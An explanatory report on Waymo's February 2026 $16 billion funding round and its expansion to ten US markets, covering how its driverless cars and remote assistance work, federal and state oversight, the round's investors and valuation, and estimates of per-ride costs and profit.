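# Waymo's $16 billion funding round and its expansion to ten US cities in February 2026

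## What is Waymo, and how did it reach 2026?

Waymo is an American company that develops self-driving cars and runs a taxi service with them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns most of it. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and three weeks later it began carrying passengers in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Those four launches brought the number of metropolitan markets it serves to ten. Waymo counts the whole San Francisco Bay Area, which includes many towns, as one market.

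Waymo's cars are robotaxis, or taxis that drive themselves. Riders order one with a phone app and pay a base fee plus a charge for time and distance, much as they would with Uber or Lyft, according to Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024).

### What "driverless" means

A driverless car operates with no human driver aboard, not even a safety driver, who is a trained person at the wheel of a self-driving car who can take over if something goes wrong. Waymo calls this "fully autonomous" operation, and according to its *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020), no human controls the car remotely either. When the software needs help deciding what to do, remote assistance staff answer its queries, but they do not steer the car in real time.

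SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's usual reference. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but a person must watch the road and supervise. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow freeway traffic, but someone must be ready to take over on request.

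A Level 4 car doesn't need that person. If a part fails, or if the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the system must bring the car to a safe state by itself, so a passenger may sleep throughout the ride. A Level 5 car would do the same on any road and in any weather that a reasonably skilled driver could handle. Nobody sells a Level 5 car. The robotaxi services in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta are Level 4, according to *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

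The levels describe which driving tasks the person and the machine are each supposed to do, not how well the machine does them. The manufacturer decides which level its own system belongs to, and SAE International sets no performance requirements for any level, so a Level 4 car could still drive terribly. Only crash data can show whether Waymo's cars crash less than people do.

Every Level 4 system works within limits, which may include the type of road, weather, light, speed or location. Passengers mostly notice the limit on location, because the cars accept rides only within a mapped service area. SAE International notes that a company may also set limits for business reasons, such as revenue or risk, so a small service area does not prove that the cars would fail outside it.

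### From a Google project to six markets

Waymo started in 2009 as a secret project inside Google, according to the Associated Press report *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (Liedtke, 2026). Its engineers took their first rides that year on the streets of Palo Alto, California. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, a blind man, rode through Austin in Firefly, a small prototype with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Waymo (2020) described that trip as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. The project became a separate company under Alphabet in December 2016 and took the name Waymo.

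Waymo's taxi service began in Phoenix, Arizona, where the company started inviting early riders in 2017 to use its Chrysler Pacifica minivans. It launched its public app, Waymo One, in late 2018. At first every car had a safety driver, New Atlas reported. By 2020, between 5 and 10 percent of rides were driverless, and these were limited to a group of riders who had signed non-disclosure agreements. On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public, starting with people who already used the app and admitting others over the following weeks.

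That first driverless service area covered about 50 square miles, according to Carscoops. Waymo planned to bring back some safety drivers later in the year to serve about 100 square miles, an area it could not yet cover without them.

Waymo's next city was San Francisco, where it started commercial operations in August 2023, gradually admitted riders from a waiting list, and opened the service to everyone on June 25, 2024. By then nearly 300,000 people had signed up, and Waymo was giving more than 50,000 rides a week across three urban areas, according to Waymo (2024).

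Los Angeles followed the same course more quickly. Waymo opened its service there to the public on November 12, 2024, eight months after the first rides for a limited group (Liedtke, 2024). The service covered nearly 80 square miles, and Waymo (2024) reported a waiting list of nearly 300,000 people, about as many as in San Francisco.

In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo offered rides through Uber's app instead of its own. From March 4, 2025, people in Austin who ordered an ordinary Uber might be offered a Waymo car at the same price, and they could decline it and wait for a human driver. The Austin service initially covered 37 square miles (Uber, 2025). Atlanta opened on the same terms on June 24, 2025, with 65 square miles. By then, about 100 Waymo cars were on Uber's app in Austin, according to a post by Uber's head of autonomous mobility (Maredia, 2025).

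Waymo launched next in Miami, on January 22, 2026, and returned to using its own app there. It invited riders in batches from a list of nearly 10,000 residents, offered rides within a 60-square-mile service area, and promised trips to the airport "soon" (Waymo, 2026).

After opening in Phoenix, Waymo took three years and eight months to open a second city, San Francisco, to everyone. It added the next four markets in nineteen months, but "open" has meant different things in different markets. Anyone with a phone could order a car in San Francisco from June 2024, while Waymo counted Miami as a market in January 2026 even though only invited riders could order one there.

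Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, according to *Accelerating our global growth*, its post announcing the funding round. That was roughly three-quarters of the more than 20 million rides it had given since the service began. By the time of the round, weekly rides had passed 400,000, eight times the June 2024 figure, across six metropolitan markets: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. The fleet was small for that volume, at about 2,500 vehicles in November 2025, before service began in Miami, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Launches Miami Robotaxi Service, Testing at Airport*.

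### Who oversees a robotaxi

No single American authority licenses robotaxi services for the whole country. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the federal Department of Transportation, regulates the vehicles by writing safety standards, investigating defects and overseeing recalls. The states are responsible for how vehicles are used on the road. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, NHTSA's guide for state legislatures, lists state responsibilities that include licensing human drivers, registering vehicles, making and enforcing traffic law, and regulating insurance.

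This division made sense when the car and the driver were separate. In a robotaxi, the equipment that NHTSA regulates also does the driving, which a state would license a person to do, and neither NHTSA nor the states have fully adapted. NHTSA designed its standards mainly around cars with human drivers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The field also has no agreed method for testing how safe a Level 4 system is. In July 2026, the Trump administration was working on federal requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

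In the meantime, states and some cities grant permission to operate, and their rules differ widely. Washington, D.C., for example, still required a driver in the car in the summer of 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

A second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents to establish their causes and recommend changes. It cannot order a recall or require a company to follow its recommendations. By the end of January 2026, both agencies were investigating Waymo.

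### How an investigation leads to a recall, and sometimes to another investigation

The federal government has no approval process specifically for robotaxis, so NHTSA does much of its work on them after something has gone wrong. Its Office of Defects Investigation reads complaints from owners, reports from manufacturers and police, and news stories. No set number of complaints triggers a case. A separate order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, which matters for a firm like Waymo because its passengers do not own the cars they ride in.

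If the office sees a possible pattern, it usually opens a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. Investigators write to the manufacturer for information and study the reply. They can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a more technical inquiry. The manufacturer can also recall the vehicles at this point. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and eighteen for an engineering analysis.

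When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, federal law requires it to notify NHTSA and recall the vehicles, giving owners a free repair or another remedy. NHTSA can order a recall but rarely has to. Manufacturers start the vast majority themselves, with little or no involvement from the agency, according to *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a guide for car makers by the law firm Honigman. In either case, the manufacturer files a public report on the defect.

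A recall often sends privately owned cars back to a garage, even if the fault is in the software. When Ford recalled some of its Maverick pickups in 2024 because the rear-view camera picture could freeze, dealers had to install new software. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it does not have to notify private owners or wait for them to book appointments. If a robotaxi does something dangerous in traffic, the likely cause is a driving decision made by the software, which Waymo can correct with an update across the fleet. A fault in the brakes or the battery would still mean work on each car.

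In one case, Waymo repaired its cars before it filed the recall. NHTSA had examined reports that Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, during a preliminary evaluation numbered PE25013. Waymo finished updating the software on all the affected cars on November 17, 2025, and filed the recall, numbered 25E084, more than three weeks later, on December 10. No car needed further work by then.

If NHTSA has reason to doubt that a recall fixed the defect, it can open an investigation called a recall query, again with a target of eight months. It opened one on the Ford cameras in October 2026, after five owners complained that the picture still froze. On November 6, 2026, it opened another on Waymo's school-bus recall, because reports of cars passing stopped buses had continued after the update.

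## How does a Waymo car drive, and when does it ask a person for help?

Many times a second, a Waymo car works out where it is, detects what is around it, predicts what other road users will do next, and chooses a path. Software in the car handles all of this, and Waymo calls the software and sensors together the Waymo Driver. Remote assistance staff get involved when the software sends them a question. In California, the cars stop and get this help about once every 200 miles.

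### Following one ride

Waymo makes a detailed map of an area before its cars carry passengers there. During a ride, the car matches what its sensors pick up against this map to find its exact position, according to Automotive Dive. Satellite positioning alone can be several meters off, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The map also records fixed features, such as lanes and crossings, so the software doesn't have to identify them again on every trip.

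The car still has to detect everything the map leaves out, such as other vehicles, pedestrians or a trash can that has blown into the road. It does this mainly with cameras, lidar and radar.

Cameras pick up color and fine detail, and the car needs them to tell a red light from a green one. But they rely on light from other sources, and rain, dirt or ice can block their view.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and uses their reflections to measure the distance to each point they hit. Together the points form a three-dimensional picture of the street. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works at night as well as by day. Short-range lidars around the car give the software accurate distances to the objects the cameras show. In announcing its sixth-generation system, Waymo (2026) said this is most important when a few centimeters matter, such as when someone opens the door of a parked car.

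Radar uses radio waves to measure how far away things are and how fast they are moving, and it works in rain, snow and darkness. The car also has microphones, which Waymo calls external audio receivers. They can often detect a siren and the direction it is traveling before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

The sensors' coverage overlaps, so lidar and radar can still detect a pedestrian when the sun or a dirty lens spoils the camera image. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone.

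By the time a car reaches the spot where a cyclist is now, the cyclist will have moved, so the software has to predict where everyone nearby is going and choose a path that stays clear of them. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's global head of operations, described an example in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated February 17, 2026. A remote agent had suggested a path to a car, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into the space. It moved once the road had cleared.

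The software also needs a route for the whole trip, and Waymo can rule out entire types of road. In November 2026, Waymo took its cars off all US freeways after a ban in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Until then, it had allowed them on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

A Waymo car is Level 4, so it has to bring itself to a safe state, which California's regulations call a "minimal risk condition", when something fails. The sixth-generation system has backup steering and brakes for this purpose. Ideally the car would pull over out of traffic, but it sometimes stops in an active lane, according to the *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) by the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger service in the state. Stopping there may protect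 the passenger but delay a bus or a fire engine.

### The fifth and sixth generations

Waymo had two generations of this system on the road in 2026. It used the fifth, fitted to Jaguar I-PACE cars, for the four city launches on February 24. It was just starting to use the sixth, and on February 12 it announced driverless trips with it for employees in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to APH Networks' *Waymo Begins Fully Autonomous Operations With 6th-Generation Tech*. The first vehicle with the sixth-generation system, the Chinese-made Ojai, began carrying public riders in June, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026).

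| | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| First driverless trips | March 2022, San Francisco | February 2026, Bay Area and Los Angeles |

Electrek calculated that the total number of these sensors fell by 42 percent. Nearly all of the reduction was in cameras. Each new camera has 17 megapixels, and Waymo says it would have needed more cameras to cover the same view with 5- or 8-megapixel sensors. Waymo also moved more of the image processing onto chips of its own design. Both changes make the system cheaper to build.

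When Waymo (2024) unveiled the design, it said the sensors would cover the area all around the car, up to 500 meters away. At 65 miles an hour, a car takes about 17 seconds to travel that far.

Waymo presents better driving in bad weather as the other big improvement. The cameras have built-in cleaning systems. Engineers redesigned the lidar to see better through the spray that vehicles throw up on wet freeways, and to avoid the distorted images that highly reflective signs can cause. New radar software is meant to perform better in rain and snow. Waymo says these changes will let it operate in places with extreme winters, which would open up much of the northern United States. However, its announcement gives no figures on how well the cars drive in snow or how much better they do than the fifth generation. The four cities that opened on February 24 are all in Texas or Florida, so they were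 a poor test of winter driving.

### How Waymo trains and tests the software

Waymo uses machine-learned models, which are programs that pick up patterns from large numbers of examples, because no engineer could write a rule for every way a pedestrian might step off a curb. To train a model to detect cyclists, engineers can give it sensor recordings in which the cyclists are already marked. To train a model to predict what road users will do, they can give it the first few seconds of a recording and check its predictions against the rest, which shows what each road user did.

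In the sixth generation, learned models also combine data from the sensors and adjust how each sensor works as conditions change. The sensors sit in different places on different vehicles, so Waymo has to adapt the models to each type of car.

Ordinary driving provides plenty of examples of common situations, but rare events are harder to handle. A test driver could work for decades without seeing something that happens once in a million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, so it would encounter such an event about four times a week.

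Engineers can use simulation to put a new version of the software through a situation that a real car once met, then change details, such as the speed of an approaching truck, and run it again. Nobody gets hurt if the software makes the wrong choice. In an application to the CPUC, Waymo reported billions of miles of simulated driving, compared with tens of millions of driverless miles on public roads by then.

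Simulated miles are less useful than real ones, because a simulated pedestrian may not behave like a real one and engineers cannot test a situation that they haven't imagined and that isn't in the recordings. Waymo also employs professional drivers to check the system on real roads. With every software release, it tests whether the cars still reject unsafe paths suggested by remote agents.

### What a remote agent can do

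The software sends a request to remote assistance when a situation is ambiguous. It may do this as an extra check even when it is confident enough to continue. Some requests are simple questions, such as whether anyone is still in the car or whether the seats are clean. In other cases, an agent is asked to suggest a path around an obstacle.

When traffic lights lose power, the car is designed to treat the intersection as a four-way stop, but it may ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and it then waits for the reply, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the CPUC.

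Each request goes to an available agent who has passed a certification test for that type of question. The agent looks at the situation and responds, which takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission, and then waits for a request from another car. Agents do not monitor particular cars between requests. The car's software keeps driving while a request is open, and McNamara wrote that it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent has answered. The software can also reject an agent's advice.

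The rule that agents never drive the car has one possible exception. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with fixed steering angles. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, although a person would decide when the car moves and roughly where. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

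About 70 agents were on duty at any given time that month for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines, where Waymo supervises contractors. The members of the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police and tow trucks, are all US staff.

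If a car loses its connection, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Even with a working connection, cars may have to wait if too many ask for help at once. That happened on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. But from about 5 p.m. requests came in faster than usual, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer requests.

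### What the Senate inquiry found

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. McNamara's letter was Waymo's reply. Markey's office published the findings on March 31 in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

All seven companies refused to say how often their cars get help. Waymo said the number was a trade secret, and that the raw count was not "material" because so many requests resolve themselves. It also said software improvements had substantially reduced the number of requests per mile, but nobody outside the company can check that without the figures.

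Waymo was also the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. Those agents must have a Philippine driver's license, a clean driving record and good English, but they don't need an American license. Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places its cars serve. Markey's office replied that a foreign license is no substitute for passing an American test. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that all of its remote staff work in Texas and Pennsylvania and must have US licenses (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

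Distance also delays the signal, which typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US center, and 250 milliseconds when the agent is abroad. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledged that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. The remote-driving research applies only weakly to Waymo, because its cars brake and swerve on their own. The extra tenth of a second is also small compared with the seconds an agent needs to look at the scene and answer.

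Wrong answers are a more serious concern. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus after an agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. Markey's office asked whether that agent held a US license and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, so Waymo's overseas staffing cannot explain the mistake.

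The case also points to a gap in the safeguard. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But when it asks a person a factual question because its software can't answer with confidence, it has much less information for detecting a wrong reply.

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff and said he was working on a bill to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

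### How often the cars stop for help

California provides some of the information the companies withheld from the Senate. The CPUC requires them to report "stoppage events," in which a car stops and cannot proceed without outside help. The companies must include stops of 30 seconds or more in their fleet totals and give details of each one that lasts two minutes or more.

Remote staff helped Waymo's cars in California during 161,824 stops from July to September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 1,760 stops a day, or about 4 for every 100 rides and 4.9 for every 1,000 miles.

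These are probably the CPUC's stoppage events. If so, they leave out any question that an agent answered while the car was still moving or within a few seconds of its stopping, and they may include stops where the car did not really need help. Waymo has argued that it can't always tell whether an agent's advice changed the outcome unless an expert reviews the stop, and that some of the stops it records are just cars waiting in traffic.

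The rate of stops per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles, 18 percent more than from April to June, but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Most of the extra miles were driven without a passenger. Because the number of stops rose roughly in line with mileage, the rate per ride went up, from about 3.3 stops per 100 rides to 4.

Waymo's remote assistance workload therefore depends on how far its cars drive, with or without paying riders. An empty car on its way to a pickup can get stuck behind a delivery truck as easily as a full one. If Waymo doubled its mileage in a new city before riders came, it could expect about twice as many stops and no additional fares to cover the cost of handling them. It could reduce the workload by cutting empty miles or improving the software. McNamara said in February that the software already needed less help per mile,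 but the California rate did not fall between these two quarters. Two quarters are too short to disprove a long-term trend, and requests for help are not the same as stops.

The figure of 4 per 100 rides also overstates how often passengers get stuck, because nearly 48 percent of the miles had no rider aboard. If the stops were spread evenly over all the miles, about 2 rides in 100 would have included one. The true number could be higher if the cars have more trouble in the busy places where people want to go.

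## Who put up the $16 billion, and what did it buy?

Alphabet, Waymo's parent, supplied about $13 billion of the $16 billion. Outside investors put in roughly $3 billion and got between 2 and 3 percent of Waymo.

Waymo announced the round on February 2, 2026, at a post-money valuation of $126 billion, which includes the new cash. It said the round was led by Dragoneer Investment Group, DST Global and Sequoia Capital, three investors in private technology companies. Waymo also listed "significant investments" from six other firms: Silver Lake, T. Rowe Price, Andreessen Horowitz, Tiger Global, Bessemer Venture Partners and Mubadala Capital. The remaining investors were BDT & MSD Partners, CapitalG, Fidelity, GV, Kleiner Perkins, Perry Creek Capital and Temasek. CapitalG and GV invest money from Alphabet, Waymo's parent company.

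### Who led the round?

News reports disagreed about who led the round. Liedtke (2026), in *Google raises another $16 billion for self-driving taxi unit Waymo*, wrote that Alphabet did. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) identified the leaders as three outside firms, including Sequoia and Dragoneer. Sequoia also described itself as a co-leader with the other two in *Partnering with Waymo to Reshape how the World Moves*. Dragoneer's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, called their client the lead investor in *Latham Advises Lead Investor Dragoneer Investment Group on Waymo’s US$16 Billion Funding* (2026).

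Most of the disagreement comes from the word "lead." In venture capital, a lead investor negotiates the share price and terms with the company, and the others buy on those terms. The lead often invests the most, but it doesn't have to. In its announcement, Waymo thanked Alphabet for its support as "majority investor" before naming the three lead investors. That wording is consistent with Alphabet having paid for most of the round, but a reader could easily miss it.

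The $13 billion figure comes from *Waymo seeking about $16 billion near $110 billion valuation* (Ludlow and Kirchfeld, 2026), which Bloomberg published the day before the announcement. It cited people familiar with the talks who expected Alphabet to provide about that much. Waymo declined to discuss its finances at the time, and its announcement confirmed that Alphabet was taking part but gave no amount.

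*Form 10-Q* (2026), Alphabet's mandatory report for the first quarter, states that Waymo received $16.0 billion in February, "the significant majority of which was funded by Alphabet." The report's cash-flow statement also shows $3.2 billion from selling interests in businesses that Alphabet controls. That line would normally include outside investment in Waymo but not Alphabet's own contribution, because moving cash from a parent to its subsidiary leaves the group's total unchanged.

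The line does not mention Waymo, and it may include amounts from other Alphabet businesses. If Alphabet recorded all the outside money there, outsiders paid at most $3.2 billion and Alphabet supplied at least $12.8 billion, or 80 percent of the round. That fits Bloomberg's figure well. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter shows that the line grew by another $558 million from April to June. Even if all of that was late payment for Waymo shares, Alphabet paid for more than three-quarters of the round.

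### What share of Waymo did the money buy?

Waymo announced a valuation of $126 billion, which includes the $16 billion in new cash. A day earlier, Ludlow and Kirchfeld had reported a valuation of nearly $110 billion, probably because their figure excluded that cash.

The $16 billion bought about 12.7 percent of Waymo, which was valued at $126 billion including the new money. At that valuation, an outside contribution of $3 billion would have bought 2.4 percent, and $3.2 billion would have bought 2.5 percent.

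The deal may have increased Alphabet's stake in Waymo. If Alphabet put in $13 billion of the $16 billion, it bought about 81 percent of the new shares. Its stake would have risen if it owned less than 81 percent of Waymo beforehand, and fallen if it owned more. Alphabet says only that it is the majority owner, which doesn't establish whether its stake rose or fell, but the change would have been small. A 75 percent stake would have become about 76 percent, and a 90 percent stake about 89 percent.

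The $126 billion valuation is also an extrapolation, because it applies the price investors paid for the new shares to every share in the company. New shares in private companies often carry rights that older ones lack, such as getting paid first if the company is sold at a low price. Waymo did not disclose the terms of its new shares, but if they carry such rights, the older shares are worth less than the valuation implies.

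### How does the price compare with earlier rounds?

Waymo first took money from outside investors in March 2020, when Silver Lake, the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board and Mubadala Investment Company, an Abu Dhabi state fund, led a $2.25 billion round (Hawkins, *Waymo rakes in $2.25 billion in self-driving unit’s first external fundraising*). A year or so later, analysts estimated that Waymo was worth about $30 billion (Liedtke).

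In October 2024, Waymo raised another $5.6 billion from Alphabet and others, according to Heinzl and Ludlow (2024), in *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*. Alphabet led the round. Six earlier backers joined it: Andreessen Horowitz, Fidelity, Perry Creek, Silver Lake, Tiger Global and T. Rowe Price, according to OODA Loop's *Alphabet’s self-driving unit Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round*. All six invested again in 2026, alongside new investors Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia.

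| | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $5.6 billion | $16 billion |
| Valuation | Above $45 billion | $126 billion |
| Share of the company sold | About 12% | 12.7% |
| Rides | Under 5 million in 2024 | 15 million in 2025 |
| Valuation per ride | Over $9,000 | $8,400 |

Waymo sold about the same fraction of itself in the 2026 round as in the 2024 one, but raised nearly three times as much money. Part of the rise in valuation is the new cash, so it is fairer to compare the $45 billion valuation after the 2024 round with the $110 billion valuation before the 2026 one. By that measure, the value of the existing business grew about 2.4 times in sixteen months. Annual rides more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, so the company's valuation per annual ride fell slightly.

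The investors still paid a high price. The valuation came to $42 million for each of the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February 2026. The cars themselves are worth far less, so most of the price must reflect rides that Waymo has yet to sell. Current results could not justify it either. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

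Sequoia's published case for investing starts with the size of the market. It values global transportation at $7 trillion, and Waymo's $126 billion valuation is less than 2 percent of that. This is a weak argument by itself because it doesn't show how much of the market robotaxis can win or how much profit they would make. Sequoia also argues that Waymo's lead will compound because every mile makes the system safer and each new city makes the next more valuable.

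The argument about data is more specific, and it could justify a high price if more driving keeps improving the cars in ways rivals can't match. But extra miles don't automatically improve everything, since the rate of stops for remote help in California hasn't changed.

### Why did Alphabet let outsiders in?

Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, so it did not need the other investors' $3 billion.

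But Alphabet was spending heavily on data centers and raising money for itself. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $35.7 billion on property and equipment and raised $31.1 billion by issuing bonds. In the second quarter it issued $30.4 billion of common stock and $19 billion of preferred stock. Any outside money for Waymo saved Alphabet some cash, but $3.2 billion would have covered only about eight days of its first-quarter spending on property and equipment. Alphabet has not explained why it included outside investors, but there are more plausible reasons than saving cash.

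One reason to bring in outside investors is the price. When a parent buys new shares in its own subsidiary, it benefits from a low price, which gets it more shares and leaves the other owners with a smaller fraction. Waymo's earlier backers therefore had reason to want somebody other than Alphabet to set the price. Waymo's employees also own shares, and a price negotiated with outsiders gives them a better idea of what those shares are worth. The price is an imperfect test of Waymo's value, because the outsiders bought such a small part of the company and may have received special terms, but they did risk about $3 billion of their own money.

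Outside investors can also become useful partners. In 2020 they included Magna, a car parts maker that could help Waymo with its vehicles. The 2026 investors are all financial firms, so they can mainly offer more money and introductions to other investors. Two of them, T. Rowe Price and Fidelity, bought shares in February and also lent Waymo money in October.

The most speculative reason is that Alphabet may be preparing to separate from Waymo. Alphabet could spin Waymo off as an independent company, or Waymo could sell shares on a stock exchange in an initial public offering. Liedtke wrote that the new valuation might feed "recurring speculation" about a combination of the two. Well-known investors and a recent market price make a company easier to list, but they are also useful to one that stays private. Waymo's announcement did not mention a listing.

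In March 2026 Alphabet agreed to give up control of GFiber, its internet service, by putting it into a new company in exchange for $1.5 billion in cash, a $2 billion note and a 49.99 percent stake. It expected the deal to close in late 2026. The deal is evidence that Alphabet will give up control of some businesses, but much weaker evidence that it plans to do so with Waymo, because Alphabet was taking money out of GFiber a month after putting about $13 billion into Waymo.

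### What financing has followed?

Waymo borrowed money for the first time in October 2026. Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led a $5 billion loan, and ten other lenders joined them, according to Dina (2026) in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. Steve Fieler, Waymo's chief financial officer, said the debt would give the company more financial flexibility. Unlike the February investors, the lenders get interest instead of a share of the company, so the loan does not dilute the existing owners.

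Early in the talks, Waymo was looking for a smaller loan of $2 billion to $3 billion, according to Octus' *Waymo seeking up to 3B from private lenders to fuel growth*. One of Octus' sources said even this would be among the largest financings on record for a company that loses money before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Waymo expects to use some of the loan to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

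The loan was expensive by Alphabet's standards. Bloomberg's sources put the interest rate at 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark. In March, Alphabet was paying 1.5 to 2.25 points above a benchmark on its own credit facilities. The loans may differ in other ways, but a gap of 3 points or more would cost Waymo at least $150 million a year on $5 billion. Alphabet could probably have borrowed the money more cheaply and passed it on to Waymo.

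The higher rate suggests that the lenders judged Waymo on its own finances and were not counting on Alphabet to repay them. A company that expects to become independent would want to build its own credit record. But Alphabet might also prefer a separate loan to limit its potential losses on robotaxis, so the debt does not show whether a spin-off is planned.

By December 4, 2026, Waymo was also discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, according to the Chinese news report *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026). Blackstone and Sequoia were in talks to lead the purchase of about $500 million in shares. The talks were at an early stage, the amounts could change, and the sale had not begun.

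A valuation of $140 billion would be 11 percent higher than February's, even though Waymo had taken its cars off US freeways the month before. The $3 billion that outsiders invested in February would be worth about $3.3 billion, ignoring any new shares issued since. The valuation rose much faster between the 2024 and 2026 rounds. The fleet has also grown faster than the valuation since February, so at 4,000 cars, the valuation per car would fall from $42 million to $35 million.

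The buyers would pay the employees, so the sale would not fund Waymo's expansion. It would let staff cash out some of their shares while the company remains private, which removes one of the usual pressures to go public. Waymo had not announced plans to list its shares.

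## What does a robotaxi ride cost Waymo, and can the service pay?

Waymo does not publish the cost of a ride, so outsiders have to estimate it. In early 2026, a ride probably brought in about $14 and cost about $11, including the car and its upkeep but not the pay of the engineers who write the software. That thin margin depends on several guesses and is tiny compared with the company's other spending.

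### What one car earns and costs

In *Booking.com of robotaxi*, Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, put Waymo at about 500,000 paid rides a week in February 2026. That is an average of about 24 rides a day for each of Waymo's 3,000 cars, including those that were charging or in the workshop.

Sacra also estimated that Waymo was taking in $355 million a year at that point, which works out at $13.65 a ride. The average fare was higher, at about $18, according to om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026). Some of the gap may be discounts or Uber's cut of rides ordered through its app, but one of the estimates could also be wrong. At $13.65 a ride, a car giving 24 rides a day earns about $120,000 a year.

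The biggest cost is the car. Live in the Future, a blog, estimates that a Jaguar with its sensors loses $43,750 of value a year, or $175,000 over four years. It adds $8,000 a year for insurance, but it uses the same amount for Tesla's robotaxis, so the figure can't reflect either company's crash record.

Electricity is cheaper, at an estimated $7,000 a year per car. Waymo's fleet drove about eight miles for every ride in February, including the empty miles, which works out to about 70,000 miles a year per car. The estimate assumes that a car uses half a kilowatt-hour per mile and that Waymo pays 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

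Remote assistance costs Waymo less than 60 cents a ride, assuming agents cost $25 an hour. With one agent on duty for every 43 cars, each car uses about 204 hours of an agent's time a year, which comes to about $5,000. The true cost of the agents may be lower, because about half of them work in the Philippines, but the estimate leaves out supervisors and the team that deals with collisions.

Cleaning, repairs and depots are the hardest costs to estimate. Waymo contracts with Moove for charging and maintenance, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, which estimates Waymo's total cost at about $1.40 a mile. If that covers every mile, with or without a passenger, a car costs $98,000 a year to own and run. Subtracting the items above leaves $34,000, or $94 a day, for cleaning, tires, repairs, parking and everything else. The $1.40 probably includes empty miles, because if it applied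 only to miles with a passenger, the total would be about $52,000, which is less than depreciation, insurance, charging and remote assistance combined.

| One Jaguar for one year | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $120,000 | 8,760 rides at $13.65, from estimates by Sacra |
| Depreciation | $43,750 | Estimate by Live in the Future |
| Insurance | $8,000 | Estimate by Live in the Future |
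| Charging | $7,000 | Assumed 10 cents a mile |
| Remote assistance | $5,000 | Waymo's staffing level, assumed $25 an hour |
| Cleaning, repairs, depots and other | $34,000 | Remainder of the $1.40 a mile estimated by Sacra |
| Profit | $22,000 | About $2.50 a ride |

### Which inputs decide between profit and loss?

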